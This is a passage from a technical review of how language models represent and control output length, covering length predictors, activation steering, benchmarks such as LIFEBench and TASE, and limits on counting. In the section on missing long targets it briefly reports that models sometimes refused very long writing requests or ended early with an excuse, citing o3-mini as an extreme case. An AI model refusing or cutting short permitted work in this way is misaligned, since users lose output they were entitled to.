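Zhang and colleagues also show that weighting every response equally in training can bias a predictor, because each token in a long response then gets less weight than one in a short response. For a prompt that leads equally often to responses of 100 and 400 tokens, a predictor trained on squared errors with those weights would learn to predict 160 tokens at the start, not the mean of 250. The dynamic predictor of Xie and colleagues is trained this way, whereas Zhang and colleagues give every token the same weight.

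In a comparison on maths problems, both teams' methods predicted the length of responses by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Input | Average relative error | Mean absolute error, tokens | Within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, static | Prompt | 32.6% | 228.3 | 35.3% |
| Value model | Prompt | 26.9% | 194.4 | 42.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, dynamic | Prompt and response so far | 26.7% | 218.7 | 30.7% |
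| Value model | Prompt and response so far | 15.1% | 155.6 | 60.7% |

The value model is a separate language model trained to estimate the value at each token from the text. It has no access to the hidden states of the model writing the response, yet it predicted the remaining length better than a method that does. Larger versions were more accurate, with relative error on maths prompts falling from 17.0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.8% at 32 billion. A capable enough model can therefore forecast remaining length accurately from the text alone, so an accurate forecast isn't by itself evidence that the model writing the response holds such an estimate internally.

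This also affects how to interpret the jump at "Wait". Zhang and colleagues looked for tokens at which their model's estimate changed more than one additional token would explain. The words "wait", "think" and "try" were associated with shifts towards longer responses, and "therefore", "clearly" and "perfect" with shifts towards shorter ones. Since a separate reader can learn these associations, a similar jump in a probe's estimate may reflect what usually follows these words.

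An external estimate of remaining length can still help a language model control its output length. At each step, Zhang and colleagues used the value model to score the likely next tokens and chose the one whose predicted remaining length best matched the target. When requests specified an exact number of tokens, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the requested length from 71% to 44% without changing its weights.

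A softer version makes tokens that lead to shorter responses more likely. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B solved 86.3% of GSM8K problems using an average of 192 tokens, compared with 81.0% at 198 tokens when the prompt stated a budget and the software enforced it. Generation takes 1.9 times as long with the extra model, even when the software uses it only at uncertain steps.

*LEAP* cautions that better length predictions don't necessarily make a server faster, because the predictor adds overhead and the scheduler may need only a rough order of requests. A single predicted length also doesn't show the risk of an unusually long response. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* therefore fits a distribution of lengths to each request and gives lower priority to requests with a substantial chance of running long. In its tests against three other schedulers,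 this reduced the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 for live requests and raised throughput by a factor of 1.42 for offline generation.

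## Lengthening and shortening text by changing activations

Researchers have made models write longer or shorter summaries, maths answers and chains of reasoning by changing activations, the values computed inside the network. These experiments show that certain units and directions influence length. They are weaker evidence that the model's own count or forecast controls length, because changing activations can lengthen text in several ways.

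### Scaling and adding

One method multiplies chosen units by a constant factor. If unit i has the value a(i) and the factor is s, then

new a(i) = s × a(i)

The other method is steering with an added vector, which turns the hidden state h into h + αv.

Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 turns 0.2 into 2 and −0.2 into −2 but leaves zero unchanged, so the effect of scaling depends on the unit's existing value. Scaling can exaggerate a signal that is already present, or reverse it if the factor is negative. Adding a vector makes the same change at every token, so it supplies a signal whether or not one was already present.

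Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, controlled the length of a model's reasoning with a vector built by contrasting short and long reasoning. Their main experiments were about safety, and they show that such vectors can affect unrelated abilities. A vector that made Gemma-2-9B's answers safer also lowered its accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 75.7% to 71.7%.

### Scaling units in the second layer

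Moon and colleagues scaled the units in the second layer's attention output that best predicted the step number. They scaled these units at every generated token because scaling them only at the first token did not control length effectively.

They measured length by the compression ratio, which is the number of tokens in the summary divided by the number in the source, and compared it with the reference summary's ratio. They measured content with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order. The results for Llama-2-13B were as follows.

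| Model and prompt | Negative factors | Positive factors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Priming | Longer summaries | Shorter summaries | Rose, even at a factor of 10 |
| Original, No-constraint or Length | Longer, but less consistently | No shortening | Fell slightly at −10 and 10 |
| Fine-tuned, all prompts | Longer summaries | Shorter summaries | Fell at large factors with Priming |

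With the Priming prompt, scaling just one unit consistently changed the compression ratio. The effect was weaker with the other two prompts, even though the Length prompt gives the number of tokens to delete. This is probably because the best units under those prompts predicted the step poorly, so scaling them changed less of the signal.

ROUGE-L tends to be higher for summaries closer to the reference length, so human ratings are a better check on content. On a scale from 1 to 5, a factor of 10 lowered rated informativeness from 3.70 to 3.63 in the original model and from 3.31 to 3.19 in the fine-tuned one.

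One example shows what the scaling did to a 22-word sentence about a footballer who might miss a match.

| Factor | Words in the summary | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | The same words as the unscaled summary, in a worse order |
| 1 (unscaled) | 7 | |
| −5 | 10 | Adds the player's name |
| −10 | 19 | Copies all but the first three words of the source |

Moon and colleagues list the first summary as having six words, but the printed sentence has seven, so it isn't shorter. With a factor of −10, the model almost stopped summarising. In this task, a summary gets longer when the model deletes less, so the units may affect how readily it drops words rather than its count of the words written. In another example, the same factor had the opposite effect and reduced a nine-word summary to "S."

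Scaling the units that predicted the step number worst left the length almost unchanged. Scaling the units that predicted it best affected the length of translations and story endings as well as summaries. But in models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share keys and values, scaling controlled length only after fine-tuning. This was true even of Llama-3-8B, whose step number probes could read almost perfectly, so being able to read a count from a layer doesn't mean that scaling a few of its units will change the length.

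### Adding the direction for remaining length

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the weights of their probe for remaining length. The probe reads all layers at once, so they took the part of its weights, w, that applies to one layer and added

α × w / ‖w‖

to that layer's hidden state at every position. Dividing by the length of w, written ‖w‖, makes α the size of the push. They ran all 1,319 GSM8K test prompts at each strength, with the same random seed. The results at layer 24 of 32 were as follows.

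| Strength α | Mean length, tokens | Cut off at 1,024 tokens | Surprise to the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 110.6 | 0.0% | 0.57 |
| −8 | 155.3 | 0.0% | 0.31 |
| −4 | 212.7 | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 227.1 | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| +4 | 240.0 | 0.7% | 0.19 |
| +8 | 282.9 | 2.1% | 0.26 |
| +12 | 741.2 | 58.0% | 0.33 |

Between −8 and +8, length rose steadily with α. Part of the increase at +8 comes from the additional 1.6% of responses that reached the limit. If those responses would otherwise have had average length, they account for about 13 of the 56 extra tokens.

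At the other two layers they tried, steering quickly became unreliable as its strength increased. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened responses, and at +8 most of them reached the limit. At layer 16, 67% of responses reached the limit at +4, and −12 made the average response longer instead of shorter. The team chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing these results, so the smooth curve is the best result from three layers.

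The last column of the table is the average negative log-probability that the unsteered model gives to each token of the steered text. Merzouk and colleagues use it as a measure of quality, but the score can be low even when the text has serious failures. At layer 8 with a strength of +12, every response ran to 1,024 tokens, yet the score was only 0.24, perhaps because repetitive text is easy to predict. Merzouk and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the 155-token responses may be efficient solutions or may lack necessary steps.

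### Steering towards or away from the answer

A vector can also come from the difference between continuing and finishing. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B to label each reasoning step and put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden states just before these labels and the marker, and calculated

v = average over steps k of [h(before the answer marker) − h(before step k)]

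Adding v moves the state towards a region associated with termination and shortens the reasoning, while subtracting it has the opposite effect. The team steered either the last five layers or five middle layers.

Length changed fairly smoothly up to a strength of about 0.8. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by about 1%, and at strengths up to 0.5, under 1% of responses looped. From about 0.8, the model began repeating steps without making progress, so the extra text no longer added reasoning.

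Steering very weakly away from the answer, at a strength of 0.05, raised GSM8K accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Inserting "Wait, let me double check." before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points.

It's not entirely clear at which tokens Sun and colleagues added the steering vector. They describe adding it just before the answer marker, but they estimate the extra computation as if they added it at every token. Adding it only before the marker can keep the model reasoning when it was about to stop, but can't explain shorter reasoning. Steering at every token could also change how the model writes before it reaches that point.

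The vector might do little more than make the answer marker more likely than another step label. Some evidence suggests the underlying states are more general, because classifiers trained on them also recognised when an answer was coming in solutions without the prescribed format, with up to 92% accuracy. But this result only concerns what the states contain, so the added vector could still work mainly by changing how likely the two labels are.

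Sheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence about stopping. Their difficulty vector didn't change the length of the final answer, so it doesn't make the model wordier everywhere. It did change the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and they conclude that the vector controls reasoning length through this marker. But a model steered to treat a problem as harder should also be less ready to stop, so the score could have changed because the model treated the problem as harder.

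Moderate lengthening raised average accuracy on three sets of maths problems by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points across five models, so at least some of the added reasoning was useful.

### Changing the style of reasoning

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) began by noticing that one model's shortest reasoning tended to start with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the reasoning to start with "To" made responses 5.4 times shorter in a 7-billion-parameter model, which kept 60% of its original accuracy, and 3.3 times shorter in a 32-billion-parameter model, which kept 68%.

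This gave the team pairs of fast and slow reasoning for the same problem. They compared the hidden states at the end of each pair's opening segments and extracted the main direction in which the states differed. Adding this direction at every token produced shorter, more direct derivations, while subtracting it produced more checking and backtracking.

At the four strengths tested, speeding the models up gave accuracy 8.2 to 11.4 points higher than cutting off the original reasoning at a similar length and asking for the answer. The sped-up models had to reach the answer by a shorter route, which would explain why speeding them up worked better than stopping them partway. Slowing the models down raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points over unsteered reasoning.

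SEAL, a method described in the efficient-reasoning survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), divides reasoning more finely, into execution, reflection and transition, and builds steering vectors from these categories. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that the three types occupy separate directions and that steering towards execution reduces excessive deliberation. These vectors can change the length without containing a count, because a model that checks its work less often will write less.

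### A push after the last attention layer

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, tried to steer a signal closer to a token count. They trained a linear probe to predict progress, which is the current token's position divided by the total number of reasoning tokens. Progress is 0.5 at the halfway point, whether the reasoning has 200 tokens or 2,000. They then added the probe's weights, θ, to the final hidden state to make the model appear further along in its reasoning.

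Larger strengths consistently shortened the reasoning. In one setting, the average fell from about 500 tokens to under 350. The table shows how many problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered in a 500-problem maths test under three token limits. Each cell gives the number of correct answers, then the number of wrong ones.

| Version | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
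| Original | 36 / 2 | 154 / 2 | 278 / 2 |
| Prompt asking for conciseness | 53 / 6 | 211 / 3 | 316 / 5 |
| Progress vector, strength 100 | 100 / 6 | 201 / 12 | 284 / 12 |
| Both | 148 / 12 | 256 / 34 | 300 / 37 |

The vector helped most at the tightest limit, where the original model rarely finished. At 2,048 tokens, the prompt alone did better than either the vector alone or the two combined. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the error rate did not increase. This is roughly true at 512 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens the share of wrong answers rose from under 1% to 4% with the vector and to 11% with both methods. Some of the additional answers may be to harder problems.

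The authors also conclude that the progress signal actively controls the model's reasoning. The place where they added the vector makes this doubtful. A model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the final hidden state with that token's output vector, u. With the added vector, the score becomes

u · (h + αθ) = u · h + α(u · θ)

The second term is the same at every step, so the vector raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount. If the model rescales the hidden state after the vector is added, the size of these changes varies, but the favoured tokens stay the same. The vector could shorten reasoning by making "Wait" less likely and the end marker more likely. No later attention layer receives the altered progress signal, so the experiment can't show that the model uses this signal to decide when to stop.

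### Three explanations for a change in length

Steering could lengthen text by changing the model's estimate of how much it has written or still has to write. It could also make the model less likely to stop at points where the text could end, or make its style wordier or more cautious. These three explanations predict different changes in the text.

| Explanation | What should happen to the text |
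|---|---|
| Changed count or forecast | The model adjusts its level of detail early and ends near the length that the altered signal implies |
| Lower chance of stopping | The text stays much the same up to its usual end, then continues with more steps, checks or repetition |
| Wordier or more cautious style | Each step gets longer, or the model checks more often, from the start |

A small change in the chance of stopping can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model writes in steps of 40 tokens and has a 20% chance of stopping after each. It will write five steps, or 200 tokens, on average. If steering lowers the logarithm of the odds of stopping by 0.5, the chance falls to about 13%, and the average rises to 7.6 steps, or about 304 tokens. The average response is then about 50% longer, even though steering hasn't changed any count represented in the model.

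This could explain the results of Merzouk and colleagues at layer 24. States near the end of a response differ from earlier ones in how likely the end-of-sequence token is, so a probe for remaining length may pick up that difference. Layer 24 is also late enough for the added vector to affect this token's score fairly directly. Merzouk and colleagues note that the opposite effects of positive and negative strengths are consistent with a specific length direction, but any direction that changes the end-of-sequence token's score would also have opposite effects when reversed.

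The second layer, where Moon and colleagues intervened, is a better place to look for a changed count, because a change there can still affect nearly all of the model. If a unit's activation moves away from zero as the summary grows, multiplying it by a large positive factor would make the summary appear further along, and a negative factor would make it appear less far along, which fits the observed signs. But the 19-word example is nearly a copy of its source, which fits a weaker tendency to delete words just as well.

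A change of style is the most natural explanation for Lin and colleagues' result, since they built their vector from two styles and observed both in the steered text. The explanations can also overlap, because a model that is less likely to finish has to keep writing, and more checking is an obvious way to continue.

### Experiments that could decide

The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same size at the same layer. If random vectors changed length as much as the probe's direction does, the effect would not be specific to the probe's direction. Merzouk et al. state that they did not run this control. Lin et al. and Eisenstadt et al. compared their methods with other ways of shortening or lengthening reasoning, such as prompts and early exits. Those comparisons test whether steering is useful, but not whether the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

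In the closest test, Moon and colleagues scaled the units that predicted the step worst. The result shows that not every unit in the layer affects length, but the comparison is fair only if both groups of units normally have values of similar size, because multiplying a unit that is always near zero by 10 hardly changes it.

Steering with random directions could rule out general disturbance as the cause of a length change, but it can't show whether steering changed a count or a tendency to stop. To test this, researchers could leave the hidden states alone and lower the score of the end-of-sequence token until the average length matched that of the steered responses. If both methods produced similar text, there would be no need to assume that steering changed a count. Researchers could also remove the part of the steering vector that directly affects this token and see whether the length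 still changed.

Ablation removes the model's own signal. If u is a direction with a length of 1, and m is the average value of u · h over many texts, the altered state is

h − (u · h)u + mu

This keeps the signal at its average value, so it no longer varies during the response. If the model relies on the signal, responses should end at less appropriate points even if their average length stays the same. Setting the factor to 0 in Moon and colleagues' method would do something similar for single units.

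Patching could show whether the signal works as a quantity. Researchers would take the value of the signal from another response, with hidden state h′, and insert it into the current one:

h + (u · h′ − u · h)u

Suppose the current response has 150 tokens left and the other has 20. If the model uses this direction to track its remaining length, inserting values that count down from 20 should make the response end after about 20 tokens. This prediction is much more specific than predicting only that the response will be shorter, and the inserted values stay within the range the model normally produces.

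The work on line breaks includes both kinds of test, but Merzouk and colleagues ran neither for whole responses. Sun, Lin and Eisenstadt and their colleagues added vectors to change reasoning length, but this doesn't show whether the unaltered model uses the signal.

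## How far models miss length targets, and the likely causes

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow a length stated in the prompt. At a target of 256 words, 22 of the models missed by 30% or less on average. At 8,192 words, GPT-4o missed by 86%, stopping after little more than 1,000 words.

### Targets from 16 to 8,192 words

The benchmark has 360 tasks: 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries. Half are in English and half in Chinese, where length is counted in characters instead of words. Each task comes with ten target lengths and three kinds of constraint ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 prompts.

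The deviation is the miss as a share of the target:

deviation = (words written − target) / target

The team converts it into a score from 0 to 100. For "equal to" requests,

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the response is too short
score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long

Suppose the target is 1,024 words and the model writes 768. The deviation is −0.25 and the score is 100 × e^(−1.25), or about 29. A response of 1,280 words is just as far from the target but scores 61, because a user can cut surplus text more easily than write what is missing. For "at most" and "at least" requests, any response that meets the limit scores 100.

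The scores for "equal to" requests show where each model starts to fail.

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
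| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

The other 21 models averaged less than 60. The top three all write out reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included drafts followed by word counts and revisions, which helped somewhat with short targets but not with long ones.

A few extreme responses can dominate the average deviation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking missed the 16-word target by 131% on average, yet it scored 58. If every response had been 131% too long, the score would have been 7, so most responses must have been much closer to the target.

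Models scored much higher on the looser constraints. Nineteen averaged over 90 on "at most" requests, and six did so on "at least" requests. But a model that always writes too little will satisfy any large maximum, so high "at most" scores at long targets are not evidence that a model tracks its length. GPT-4o, for example, scored 100 when asked for at most 8,192 words and 1.9 when asked for at least 8,192.

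### Exact sentence lengths

In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested shorter texts but accepted only exact answers. In half of their length task, the model must count the words in a given text, and in the other half it must write a sentence with an exact number of words. Lengths range from 5 to 254, counted in words for English and in characters for Chinese and Korean.

People scored 98% on the two halves combined. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 94%, but the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Claude Opus 4 scored 29% and GPT-4.1 20%. In the writing half, models on average hit the exact length over 60% of the time when asked for fewer than ten words, but less than 10% of the time when asked for more than 75. Only o3 stayed between 80% and 100% at every length.

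A constant relative error would produce much the same drop, so the drop need not mean that the model's counting breaks down. Suppose its misses follow a bell curve. If the typical miss is 0.6 words, about 60% of sentences will have exactly the right length, but if it is 4 words, only 10% will. Those misses are 9% of a seven-word sentence and 5% of a 75-word one. Exact hits become rare once the typical miss exceeds a word or two, even if the relative error hardly changes.

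Models also struggled to count the words in a given text, with average accuracy falling below 20% for texts longer than 75 words. This half of the task requires no planning, and the whole text is already in the prompt, so at least some of the difficulty lies in counting itself.

### Models of 2026

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the length value model, adapted LIFEBench to targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens and ran it on models released up to early 2026.

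| Model | Average miss, "equal to" | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |

The newer models score better than GPT-4o but miss by more on average, so they probably come close more often but occasionally write far too much. Nearly all the errors are overshoots, since the models almost never fell below a minimum.

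Recent results with word limits look better for at least some models. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, capped each brief at 3,000 words and recorded how much the models wrote before the software cut the text.

| Model | Average words | Range | Briefs that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146–2,504 | 0 of 50 |
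| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101–3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Without the 3,000-word cap, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words, so the cap clearly had an effect. All 50 of its capped briefs were within about 8% of their average length. That is very consistent for texts this long, though a cap doesn't test whether the model can write exactly 3,000 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit every time, and a higher effort setting made its briefs slightly longer.

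In *DRBench Pro* (2026), research agents had a target of 1,200 words per report. Qwen3.8 Max averaged 1,198 words over 24 reports, though individual reports could still have been too long or too short. MiniMax and GLM models tended to write too much, and Gemma too little.

As of late 2026, the best models can keep a report of 1,000 to 3,000 words near or under a stated length, but others of the same generation can't do so reliably. Exact targets are still difficult to hit, especially when they are set in tokens.

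### Words in the request, tokens in the output

Even a perfect token count gives only an estimate of the word count, but in a long text the random part of the error is small relative to the length. With the figures from the earlier 100-word example, the random error is about 34 words in a 4,000-word text.

A wrong tokens-per-word rate causes a larger error. Suppose the target is 4,000 words and the model aims for 5,200 tokens, which is right at 1.3 tokens per word. If the text is technical and its words average 1.5 tokens, the response will have 3,467 words, 13% too few.

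Targets in tokens appear to be harder for models than targets in words, though they should be easier if conversion were the main problem. On LIFEBench's word targets from 32 to 1,024, GPT-4o's scores average 69, compared with 35.5 on the token version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 47 and 30.9. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ in size, but both gaps are large. Confusing tokens with words would explain only part of them. A model that wrote 100 words for every 100 tokens requested would overshoot by about 30%, much less than GPT-4o's average miss of 74%.

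A likely reason is that people often describe texts as "500 words" long, so training data connect that phrase with texts of roughly that length. Few texts come with a token count, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Even if a hidden state contains a good count of tokens, the model may not have learned which value of that count corresponds to "500 tokens" in a prompt.

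### An approximate count

The probing results show that hidden states carry length information, so *LARFT* overstates the problem when it attributes poor length control to the absence of an internal representation of length. But this information may be too imprecise to control the length of a long response, which would have a similar effect to not having it.

LIFEBench tested for such imprecision by asking models to end each response with its word count. The reported counts were consistently closer to the target than the real lengths were. GLM-4-9B reported numbers that matched the instruction even when its text did not. A model can copy the number from the prompt, so these reports may be weak evidence of any internal count. The models whose reports were more accurate also followed length instructions better, though this could reflect general ability.

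In a more direct test, the team told models to insert a marker after every 100 words. For short and moderate targets, most models kept the intervals close to 100 words. Some became erratic as the targets grew, with Qwen2.5-7B's intervals ranging from 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking stayed accurate at every length tested.

A small relative error in a model's word count becomes a large miss in a long text. Suppose the count runs 5% high, reading 105 after 100 words. If the model stops when its count reaches the target, it will fall about 48 words short of a 1,000-word target and about 476 words short of a 10,000-word target.

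| Target | Words written | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 952 | 48 |
| 4,000 | 3,810 | 190 |

The model must err in the same direction throughout the text. If it miscounted each block of 100 words independently, by about 5 words in either direction, the errors would mostly cancel, and a 4,000-word text would typically be off by about 32 words.

A count that runs 5% high can't explain why a response stops at 2,000 words when the target is 4,000. The count would have to run 100% high. LIFEBench's results for English prompts show why miscounting is unlikely to explain the largest misses. The average response lengths below are calculated from the reported deviations.

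| Target | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 950 | 860 | 1,080 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 1,680 | 2,190 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 3,150 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 5,980 | 1,640 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the target was 1,024 or 8,192. If its count was roughly right with the shorter target, it can't have been eight times too high at the same point with the longer one, so something other than the count must have ended the responses to the 8,192-word target.

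Claude's responses grew with the target but fell short by 16% to 27%, which a biased count could explain. o3-mini was within 7% of targets up to 4,096 words but fell far short beyond that. It can write much more, since it fell short by only 12% on average when asked for at least 8,192 words. Models sometimes refused very long requests or ended the text early with an excuse, and the team cites o3-mini as an extreme case of refusal. Across all models, these refusals and early endings made up more than 10% of responses when the target was 8,192 words.

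### Limits on exact counting

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied a task that bears on whether a transformer could count exactly, even with ideal training. The model must report how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4.

One layer is enough to count exactly how often each token occurs if the hidden state has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Each token gets its own dimension, and attention adds up the vectors. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, tokens have to share directions and interfere with each other. The error of this method is then at least of order √n for some sequences of n tokens.

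Another method works with far fewer dimensions. The last token attends only to its own copies, so with c copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/c. The feed-forward network then has to turn 1/c into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that to distinguish every count up to n, this network needs a width that grows in proportion to n.

They also prove a limit for deeper models with bounded weights. For a suitable sequence of N + 1 tokens,

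error ≥ N/2 − (H × K₁ × K₂)^L × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

H is the number of attention heads per layer, L the number of layers, m the vocabulary size and d the number of dimensions. K₁ and K₂ limit how strongly the attention and feed-forward parts can amplify a difference between inputs, and R limits the size of the token vectors.

This limit barely constrains real models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 4,096 dimensions, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if the numerator were only 1, the formula would allow perfect counting up to about 700 tokens, and the numerator is probably far larger in models with dozens of heads in each of dozens of layers.

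Tracking a response's length is also easier in one respect, because all tokens that begin a word can share a single direction, so the model doesn't need a separate tally for each token in the vocabulary. The result about feed-forward width is more relevant, because a model in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues counts its tokens with the same conversion, from 1/t to t. A network of fixed size can't do this exactly for texts of any length. But feed-forward layers in current models often have more than 10,000 units, so the proof doesn't rule out exact counts at a few thousand words.

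Experiments by Yehudai and colleagues suggest that models are limited more by what they learn than by what they could compute. Small transformers trained on sequences of 50 tokens made much larger errors as soon as the sequences got longer. Among pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 counted much less accurately as length increased. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better, which the team attributes to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic data.

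These limits apply to a count computed inside the network at a single step. A reasoning model can write a draft and number its words, so each step only has to add one. This may be how o3 did so well in TASE, but the method isn't reliable. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step, it lost its place in the sequence and added items that weren't there.

### Comparing the count with the target

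A model also has to compare its count with the target length in the prompt. In line breaking, the most recent newline, usually a few dozen tokens back, stores the line width. Near the end of a 4,000-word response, the target may be more than 5,000 tokens back. Attention can reach that far, but the comparison has to keep working as the distance grows throughout the response.

LIFEBench tests whether the requested length affects a model's decision to stop. The experiment changed only the number of words in the request and measured the score and probability of the end-of-sequence token. For targets up to 2,048 words, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B gave this token a lower probability when they wrote longer responses. At very long targets, the pattern often reversed. The models evidently distinguish a request for 256 words from one for 2,048, but larger targets no longer have the right effect on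 the decision to stop.

There is less evidence that the distance between the length requirement and the response is itself a problem. When the source text in LIFEBench's continuation task was longer, scores fell for 21 of the 26 models. But LIFEBench's prompts give the source text first and the length requirement after it, so a longer source doesn't move the requirement further from the response. The detailed results also indicate that longer sources helped models write longer texts. A better test would place irrelevant text between the requirement and the start of the response.

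Models can miss a length target even when they are told the exact length of their drafts. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports more than 5,000 revision runs that failed to meet an exact length request despite this feedback.

### Stopping when the content is complete

GPT-4o may consistently write 1,000 words because it stops when its answer is complete. Once an answer has covered its points and reached a conclusion, the end-of-sequence token should become likely, whatever the target length.

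Models have a usual length for a given kind of text. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked seven models that accept images to write critiques, for which the human average was 54 words. Without a length instruction, the models averaged between 240 and 381 words. Asking for 30 to 60 words reduced the averages to between 48 and 118, and asking for 20 to 45 words reduced them only a little more, to between 37 and 97. These upper figures would have been higher if the software hadn't cut off the longest critiques at 200 tokens. The responses look like a compromise between the requested length and the usual one.

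The strongest evidence comes from giving models more to write about. LIFEBench provided four models with detailed, manually written outlines, similar to a book's table of contents, for creative writing tasks with a target of 8,192 words.

| Model | Score without outline | Score with outline | Average miss without outline | Average miss with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 71.9 | 85% | 16% |
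| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 66.6 | 57% | 9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 72.0 | 52% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 76.4 | 68% | 9% |

The scores without an outline cover all four kinds of task, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Even so, with an outline, the same models came within 9% to 16% of a target they had missed by more than half without one. They could write 8,000 words, and they didn't need a running count to get close. But the outline may have helped both by providing more content and by dividing the text into sections short enough for an approximate count to be useful.

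### Few long responses in training

A model may end an answer after 1,000 words because most of the answers it learned from were no longer than that. LIFEBench tested whether models fall short even before they learn to follow instructions, by giving four base models a few examples in the prompt and asking for 8,192 words. Average lengths ranged from 567 words for GLM-4-9B to 1,090 for Llama-3.1-8B, and some responses were refusals. LIFEBench concludes that the weakness originates in pretraining and suggests that a shortage of long texts may be the cause.

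A shortage of long text in pretraining data may not be quite the right explanation for short outputs. Books and long reports are common in that data, but a request followed by an 8,000-word response is rare. Base models also follow instructions poorly in general, so their short outputs can't be attributed to text length alone.

Further training on long outputs helps, but it has a drawback. LIFEBench includes two LongWriter models, which developers adapted for long texts, along with the original models.

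| Model | Score at 16 words | Score at 8,192 words | Average of all ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 3.7 | 38.1 |
| LongWriter, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 52.6 | 1.6 | 35.2 |
| LongWriter, based on GLM-4-9B | 35.6 | 33.7 | 37.4 |

Both adapted models did much better at 8,192 words and much worse at 16. The extra training seems to have made them write more in general, without making them better at matching a requested length.

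Newer models can write far more before they stop. In the long-story tasks of *Lost in Stories* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, compared with 8,929 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9,050 for GPT-5. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked GPT models for texts of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-4o mini's essays averaged 28,000 characters and GPT-5's averaged 313,000. At about 4.5 characters per token, GPT-5 wrote some 70,000 tokens, about a third of what the prompt asked for.

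## Supplying the count or training it in

If models miss length targets because their own count is too rough, giving them an exact count should solve the problem. This should help much less if a model stops because its answer is complete, or if it never learned to adjust its writing to a count. Researchers have tried having models write the count into the text, inserting the count from outside, and rewarding models for answers of the right length. The results help distinguish these causes.

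### A countdown before every word

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, make the model write a numbered marker before every word. The prompt tells it to start at the target length, go down by one each time, put exactly one word after each marker and stop at zero. For a target of five words, it gives this example:

<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>

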